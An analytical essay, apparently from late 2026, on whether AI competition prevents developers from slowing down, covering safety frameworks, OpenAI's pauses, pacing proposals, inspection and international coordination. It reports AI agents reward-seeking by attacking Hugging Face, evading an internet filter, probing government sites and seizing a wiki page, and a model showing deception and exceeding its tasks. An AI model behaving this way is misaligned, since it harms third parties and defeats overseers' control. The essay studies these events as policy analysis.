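| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
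| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |

The first row closely resembles the behaviour of the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which takes only as much care as its lead allows. The last row describes the situation the competition argument is about, in which Anthropic leaves itself free to continue.

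Anthropic also concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise before any careless rival had overtaken it, expecting that one might. Bostrom had described the same pattern among countries.

The old promise may have been weaker than it looked, since Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the company for giving up hard commitments but would rather it drop them openly than quietly break them later. If Anthropic would never have paused alone for long, the new wording affected its reputation more than its conduct.

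Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had written that it might adjust its own safety requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

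Under these conditions, a company cannot quietly lower its safeguards to match those of its least careful competitor. But the check on overall risk is easiest to pass when a dangerous system is already on sale, because a second one may add little to the danger. Several developers could each pass the check in turn and together add a great deal of risk.

Google DeepMind (2025) similarly warned in version 2.0 of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore acknowledged that a careless rival could lead them to weaken their own precautions.

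Google DeepMind, however, raised its security standard against misuse when it published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, reports that the new standard adds protection against insiders and against well-resourced non-state groups, including criminals. It describes the update as an improvement overall, although the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. The change suggests that competition has not steadily weakened every safeguard.

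### Less time for testing

The Decoder notes that OpenAI updated its framework shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, but was now giving some testers only days. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

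A review can be shorter without being worse if the tests run faster. OpenAI now runs many of its tests automatically, and a computer can finish overnight what once took a team weeks. But automated tests mostly look for dangers people have already thought of. If a tester needs two months to find an unexpected ability, running more standard tests won't make a one-week review long enough to find it.

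OpenAI's largest release of 2026 also came quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model called Astra. Under its framework, this broadly means that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra. So at most five weeks passed between the most serious warning in the company's framework and a public release. OpenAI added safeguards in those weeks, but the speed suggests that it was willing to accept little delay.

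### The money at stake

The companies have strong financial reasons to hurry. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). It therefore spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned, which it can keep doing only while investors expect rapid growth.

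Other companies have bet on that growth too. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, but most of it would be hard to recover if demand for AI grew slowly.

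Martin, a former US Treasury official, points out in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. When their chief executives called for a slowdown in September, AI stocks fell. Martin thinks the market's reaction gives the companies a strong incentive to keep going even if they sincerely want to slow down.

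The evidence for this pressure is good, but it doesn't show that the pressure decided any particular safety question. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that safety concerns would delay the company's share sale. OpenAI may have put caution ahead of money, or it may have sensibly avoided selling shares while the news was bad. Anthropic, by contrast, filed to go public in October. Its share structure gives new shareholders almost no control, as Fortune explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). This protects its managers from impatient investors, but they still have to pay for computing power and compete for customers who prefer a better model.

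### OpenAI stops, twice

The first pause followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that they had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

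OpenAI described its response to the attack in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Straight after the attack, it cut off research systems in which its best models could run code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The largest such run OpenAI had planned was still on hold on 18 August.

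The second pause followed a smaller failure on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company later halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

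The wider halt was probably shorter than that. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. If so, everything except the original training run stopped for about six days.

Three days into that halt, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. Reuters reported that the Wall Street Journal had also described more deception and more trouble staying within permitted tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,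 WSJ reports*, September 2026).

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold for longer | The Hugging Face attack and the warning about Astra |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days at most | An agent that reached the internet |
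| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead | Poor results in alignment tests |

Each of these decisions delayed something that OpenAI could have sold or used, but none changed the company's direction. OpenAI went on handing research to AI while it slowed some of its training. In mid-August, according to Fortune (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour, though this figure compares effort, not results.

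### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it doesn't give a total. It also reports that monitoring its models adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work being monitored.

Monitoring may matter more than either pause. If a company had a fixed amount of computing power and monitored everything at that rate, it could do only 83 per cent as much work as before. Over a year it would lose the equivalent of two months, whereas the two pauses together lasted 25 days at most. OpenAI does not monitor everything, so its loss is smaller, but this safety measure still uses computing power every day that a less careful rival could put into other work.

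It is hard to tell whether rivals gained when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The flat period began just as the company shelved the model, so customers may have left for a newer one, but prices, competition and many other things could explain it equally well.

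The delays may also have cost little money. Siddiqui reports that in September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power. A company that cannot serve all its customers loses less by postponing its next product. The replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra arrived about a month after the planned date, and it cheated less often than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. If buyers value that, the extra month may even have earned OpenAI as much as it cost.

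### Would OpenAI have stopped without an accident?

OpenAI's account differs slightly from the press's. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but conceded that the attack had shown how urgent they were. The article also attributes the pause to OpenAI's framework, which had committed the company to stop developing a model that reached the "critical" threshold until it had worked out further protections.

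That makes the Astra decision better evidence of restraint than the response to the attack. Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI ran its own tests, disliked the results and followed a rule it had written in advance. The rule lacked detail. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical comparison of the 2023 and 2025 versions, had objected that OpenAI had yet to work out how it would respond to critical capabilities. Even so, the rule appears to have affected what OpenAI did, six months after Anthropic had given up a similar one.

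The timing still leaves doubt. OpenAI issued its warning about Astra only weeks after the attack, when another accident would have been far more embarrassing. Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

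However, the federal government was not forcing OpenAI to stop. Trump told reporters the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". California penalises large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks, but by at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for OpenAI. Lawsuits are a greater danger. California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack in November, after both pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated the suit.

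So self-interest could explain much of the caution. When a company's agents break into other people's computers, the company faces lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, and stopping for two weeks is a reasonable way to limit the damage. The shelved model is the hardest case to explain this way, because no accident involving GPT-6.1 Astra had become public. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions would probably have caused one, and OpenAI would have been held responsible.

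This suggests that caution is most likely to survive competition when harm is visible, comes soon and can be traced to a particular developer, because that developer has good reason to prevent it. Developers have much less reason to prevent harm that builds up slowly across many companies, such as a loss of human influence, because nobody could sue any one of them for it.

### Letting outsiders look

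Anthropic has held back in a different way by committing, without waiting for its rivals, to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Its policy also provides for outside experts to review its risk reports on its models. These reviewers can see everything in a report except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They must keep trade secrets but can otherwise publish their disagreements. A trust that is meant to represent the public interest must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

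Such openness slows a company down very little, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a real competitive loss. It is valuable for what others can learn from it. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a page on a German wiki, and the company did not disclose the incident until outsiders found evidence of it. If companies can hide failures like that, they can also hide how fast they are progressing, and in Fudenberg and Koh's second model, hidden progress makes a joint slowdown hard to sustain. An evaluator inside the company could reassure rivals as well as the public.

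### How much a short pause can prove

By October 2026, OpenAI had slowed down twice without help from regulators and was still one of the leading developers. Semafor reports that early that year the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no single company could do this, which is false if taken literally.

The premise is the narrower claim that a company which holds back alone will fall behind, and pauses this short hardly test it. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and the rival never slows down. After a 25-day pause, the developer would still be more than two months ahead, and it could pause twice more for as long without losing its lead. The real test would come once the lead was gone and each further week of caution put the developer further behind. No frontier developer is known to have continued a pause in that position, and Anthropic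 has said in writing that it does not promise to.

The public record may also make companies look more cautious than they are, because they announce their pauses but don't announce when a team skips a test to meet a deadline. The frameworks are useful evidence because they are promises about the future, so they show how companies expect to act under pressure. On that evidence, competition has so far done more to weaken what developers will promise than to stop them from acting when something goes wrong.

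OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI keeps to these requirements for years while a rival without them catches up, that would be much stronger evidence against the premise than any two-week pause.

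## Could rivals agree to slow down, and would the agreement hold?

If every rival had to slow down at once, none would fall behind by doing so, and most of the competition argument would no longer apply. No such rule exists, but in the second half of 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began to ask for one, and some proposals are now detailed enough to examine.

### From July to December 2026

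In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They included Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Signing didn't commit them to using the tools, but Thinking Machines' chief scientist John Schulman wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Such knowledge can help in a trust game, where each rival slows down only if it expects the others to.

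In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for a slowdown. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, behaving equally badly, could do catastrophic damage. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but he argued that researchers could now use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly.

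Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. A few days earlier, Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had written that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, in a post quoted in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Both criticisms suggest judging the companies by whether they will accept a rule they cannot later withdraw from.

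Rival AI companies have not yet had to agree to slow down. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House, formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

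The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies accepted the ones listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

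In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways. It could make safety checks more uniform. But it does very little to slow the race, because a company could meet every deadline while doubling the speed at which its models improve.

### What an agreement would need

An agreement to slow the race needs a limit that everyone can measure and inspectors who can tell whether a company is keeping to it. It also needs a response to cheating that comes soon enough to matter, and legal permission for competitors to cooperate. The three steps in Amodei's plan supply different items on this list.

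| Step | What it asks for | What it would supply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's at every frontier developer | Inspection | Anthropic has committed itself; the White House accord asks only for an auditor |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress in democratic countries | A limit, and government permission to agree on it | No limit |
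| Global coordination | Agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as possible | Cover for rivals elsewhere | No agreement |

Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in order. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison is useful but not entirely encouraging, because American regulators had examiners inside the biggest banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it. An evaluator who finds a problem still needs someone with the power and will to act on it.

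Only the second step would hold companies back, and it is much harder. The companies have to choose what to limit.

### What to limit

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a poor measure of what the finished model can do, though it looks like a natural choice because outsiders can count the chips and electricity it takes. Kaplan says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better methods account for most of the recent growth in capability. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

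A fixed limit on compute therefore becomes looser each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that training methods become about six times as efficient annually. At that rate, a company limited to 10^26 operations per training run could, after two years, build a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 operations with today's methods.

Pachocki proposes limiting a result of training instead, the loss a model reaches in pretraining. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A loss of 0.69, on the usual scale, means the model is on average about as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* so that developers could begin to compare themselves. He suggests that they agree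 not to go below a certain loss until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a better way of monitoring what models are thinking.

Rivals would have to agree quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop that would have taken 16 months at the old rate takes about ten weeks at the new one.

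Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into fragments, called tokens, in different ways. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2, but one splits it into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 0.6 and 0.4. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would largely fix this.

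A harder problem is that pretraining loss doesn't capture all of a model's capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In Lorica's summary, Anthropic responded to Pachocki that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and would leave them free to use the delay to invent better training methods.

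A company could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that gives the letter Z no chance of appearing. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this trick at once, but to find subtler ones they would have to read the company's training methods and data. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit is worth adopting, since companies could correct its faults as they found them.

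Another proposal, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would limit the research itself. Each company would log every job its chips run, classify the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In their example, a company would cut the share of its computing power used to improve capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent and raise the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. A company that cannot serve all its customers, as happened to OpenAI in September, could offset part of its financial loss by using some of the former research chips to serve them.

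Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They stress that the estimate is rough and that a year is probably not enough, so governments would have to use it to work on something more lasting.

A cap on work that makes AI more capable requires deciding which work counts. Better tools for finding a model's faults can also help a company make the model stronger, and a company under a cap would have an incentive to describe its research as safety work. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases against the cap. The simplest rule would count everything a company does, but the company would then gain nothing by moving chips to safety research.

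No single measure is enough. A limit on research compute covers reinforcement learning and experiments, which pretraining loss does not capture. Pretraining loss, however, shows when a company has got more out of its permitted compute than expected. Using both would make the agreement harder to evade but also harder to negotiate.

### What inspectors could see

Chips are the easiest thing to inspect. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might use 40 per cent of that. To complete 10^26 operations in 100 days, a company would need about 29,000 of these chips. With cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. A site that size needs a grid connection and large cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

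The supply of new chips is also easy to watch. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory and send inspectors to check that it is where its owner says it is.

Even if inspectors knew where the chips were, they would need the logs that Larsen and Dean propose to find out what the chips were doing. Inspectors could compare the logs with a site's electricity use, rerun a few jobs to see whether the results match, and interview staff. In the full version of the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that companies determined to cheat could get around basic logging, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total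 computing power, a company with a cap of 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than allowed.

Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to have outside evaluators check such figures. Inspectors would also need to see unreleased models, because a limit that applied only to products would not cover them. Anthropic's data include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the last is well ahead of anything the company sells, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

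Even careful inspectors would miss several things. They cannot see an idea in a researcher's head, and a thief can copy a finished model in hours. Smuggled chips, or chips sold before registration began, may sit in undeclared buildings. Inspection would also get harder as methods become more efficient. If methods improve sixfold each year, the run that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 800 in two years, few enough to fit inside an ordinary data centre.

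*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, calls Kaplan's figures bad news for any treaty that relies on monitoring compute, since dangerous training may soon be possible on chips that nobody monitors. A reply notes that the figure covers most of the year's Claude models, so the very largest may have used more. A cheat would also need chips for more than training. Developers use enormous numbers of them for experiments and for running AI agents that do research, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A hidden site with 800 chips might reproduce an old model, but it would struggle to overtake companies with hundreds of thousands.

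### When someone cheats

Inspectors do not have to catch every violation immediately. If each monthly inspection independently has a one in five chance of finding a continuing violation, the chance of finding it within a year is 93 per cent. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much the cheat gains before being caught.

That gain could be large if researchers keep finding better methods while the agreement stops anyone from using them. If methods improved sixfold in a year, a company that then broke a limit on training could immediately get six times as much out of its permitted compute as when the freeze began. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and note that nearly every way of slowing AI creates one. Overhangs are a reason to limit research as well as training.

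Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that developers can deter cheating by promising to speed up again if a rival cheats, provided they would learn of the violation quickly. But speeding up again hurts everybody, and a company may doubt that its rivals would restart a dangerous race over a small violation. Governments have milder options. They could take a large deposit from each developer, as Tan proposed, or make chip sales conditional on inspection. Nvidia's signature on the White House accord could help with chip sales, although the accord does not call for it to refuse any buyer.

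### Permission to cooperate

American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, because such agreements usually raise prices. To a court, a joint pause could look much like such an agreement. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere risk of an antitrust case may discourage companies from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when the public would benefit.

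According to Lawfare, one leading developer has publicly said it expects to slow or pause if others near the frontier do so "in a verifiable manner". Such a statement may be lawful where a signed agreement would not be, since companies can generally respond to their rivals' public actions. But the more precisely companies state their conditions to one another, the more those statements resemble an agreement.

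Congress could remove the antitrust doubt, as it has for other industries. The Defense Production Act protects companies from antitrust claims when they carry out certain government-sponsored agreements, and the government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate their response to the pandemic. Amodei accepts that some forms of pacing need government support of this kind. Antitrust law therefore makes an agreement among companies harder to reach, but it is a weak reason to think one impossible.

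### Pledges and laws

A company can drop a voluntary pledge when keeping it hurts its business, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Three American states and the European Union now have laws that bind frontier developers within their borders, including those that never made a pledge. The Paypers describes New York's and California's laws in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), Morrison Foerster covers Illinois's in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), and The National Law Review explains the latest European changes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

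| Law | In force | Main duties | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
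| EU AI Act | In stages since 2025 | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general models; separate rules for high-risk uses | No, though regulators can order a model off the market |

None of these laws sets a maximum rate of progress. California's comes closest, though indirectly. It penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so a promise to pause in that framework would have some legal force. But the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause the month after the law took effect. The fines are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation in either California or New York.

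California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Going by Kaplan's figures, some of the most capable models of 2026 may fall below that threshold, which would exempt them from the duties the law attaches to each frontier model. The European threshold is ten times lower and covers more of them.

The laws are still useful to anyone who wants a binding limit later, because they create auditors, reporting channels and officials who understand the companies. One of them, the EU AI Act, also addresses delegation, which a limit on developers would barely affect. Even if every developer slowed down, the freight brokers could keep handing decisions to the AI they already had. The Act requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and no competitor in the EU can gain by ignoring it. But in July the EU postponed the rules for these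 uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US "can't pause" because China would not. According to Curi and colleagues, he also said that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead. A state that believes this will reject any limit that does not bind its rival.

The objection assumes that China is close enough to take advantage of a slowdown. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

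This comparison of two sites does not measure the gap between the countries. The gap in chips also matters less if a company can train a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and China is using more of its own chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December that Huawei chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models.

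The more American developers slow down, the sooner Chinese developers would catch up. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and keep their present speed. If American developers slowed to half speed, China would draw level in a year. If they slowed by a tenth, it would take five years. The United States could therefore slow down modestly on its own and stay ahead for years, but it would soon lose its lead if it slowed as much as many researchers want. The lead might shrink more slowly than these figures suggest, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy.

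China would not necessarily refuse either. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*).

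The essay weakens Bessent's claim. He treats China's refusal as a known fact, but nobody has tested it with an offer that China could inspect. But an essay doesn't establish a government's negotiating position, and a government can fear AI and still want to lead in it.

The kind of limit would affect who accepts it. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the country behind catch up, so China might like it and the United States might not. A cap on the share of computing power used for research slows both countries and roughly preserves the American lead, which reverses their interests. Anthropic has argued in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up. Chinese officials who read this alongside Amodei's call for global coordination could reasonably suspect an attempt to keep their country in second place.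 A workable treaty would probably have to offer China something in return, such as access to chips or to the benefits of American AI.

Rivals have inspected each other's sensitive sites before. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an AI slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War treaties, and missiles are easier to count than research. But an AI agreement that lasted a quarter as long as the 1987 treaty, about eight years, would still give safety researchers several times the year or two that Amodei asked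 for.

### Whom the rules would protect

The rules that leading AI companies propose may favor those companies. In June 2026, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, objects that only rich companies could afford the plan's independent tests and that the plan would suppress open models, which anyone can download and change. Smaller developers also objected in August, when the largest companies agreed with the White House on a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models.

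An agreement could spare small companies by applying only to the largest, as the New York law does with a threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. But if good methods let a small company train a dangerous model cheaply, the exemption would leave that model uncovered, and removing the exemption would bring back the burden on small companies. Public money for testing would help with the cost. Even with that money, a strict safety rule would restrict developers of open models more than others, however fairly officials applied it, because a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

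A slowdown could also preserve the present ranking of companies, which would suit Anthropic if Karpf is right that it is ahead. This again depends on the kind of limit, since a ceiling on capability would let weaker rivals catch up. The suspicion of self-interest is a good reason to keep the companies from writing the rules alone, but it does not show that a slowdown is a bad idea, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs.

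### Who would hold the power to enforce

An authority that could inspect every large data centre and forbid training would be very powerful. It would learn the companies' most valuable secrets, and its officials could favour a friendly company or keep the best AI for their own government. A strong enough enforcer could begin to resemble Bostrom's singleton, which escapes competition but has no rival to restrain it.

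Early signs in the United States justify some of this worry. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the August review framework, so the public could not tell which models it covered. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed on the December deadlines. Neither fact proves abuse, but secrecy makes abuse harder to detect.

Negotiators could divide the power so that inspectors report violations without deciding the penalty and courts can review decisions to stop a training run. The authority could also expire unless legislators renewed it. Larsen and Dean want companies' disclosures to be public, which would let outsiders check the inspectors as well. Westover and Sheffield exempt most work for customers from their limit, partly because wide access to AI spreads power. Other fields use these safeguards, and they sometimes fail. But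 an unrestrained race can also concentrate power if one company or state wins, and the winner would not have to accept any of these safeguards.

Governments would also have to decide whether the limit applied to themselves. If it stopped companies but let armies and intelligence agencies continue, the military race would go on, and the governments enforcing the limit would have the most capable AI.

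## Did people ever control the future, and what would be lost?

Any agreement to slow AI down would have drawbacks, which are worth accepting only if people would otherwise lose something that matters. Some writers who accept much of the competition argument doubt that people would. A few think humanity never controlled the future, and others think a future run by AI could be better than one run by people.

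### A log in a river

In his contest essay *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much*, Robin Hanson compares humanity to someone clinging to a log in river rapids at night, who might avoid a rock but could not choose a different river. He argues that people coordinate badly, especially over long distances and times. There is no world government, and organisations rarely plan more than a decade ahead. He concludes that the world would look almost the same today if nobody in the distant past had tried to influence it.

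In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson argued that the future "was never going to be aligned" with present values, even without AI. Human cultures have changed enormously over 100,000 years, at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times today's pace, someone who lived 80 years would see 4,000 years' worth of change. People would then live alongside stronger descendants who did not share their values, whether or not those descendants were machines.

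Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, makes a similar point about the rise of farming. Nobody decided that complex states would form, slavery would become common or diseases would spread. He thinks no generation really chooses the future while competition is strong or societies drift at random, though he says a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence. Daniel Faggella titled his interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*.

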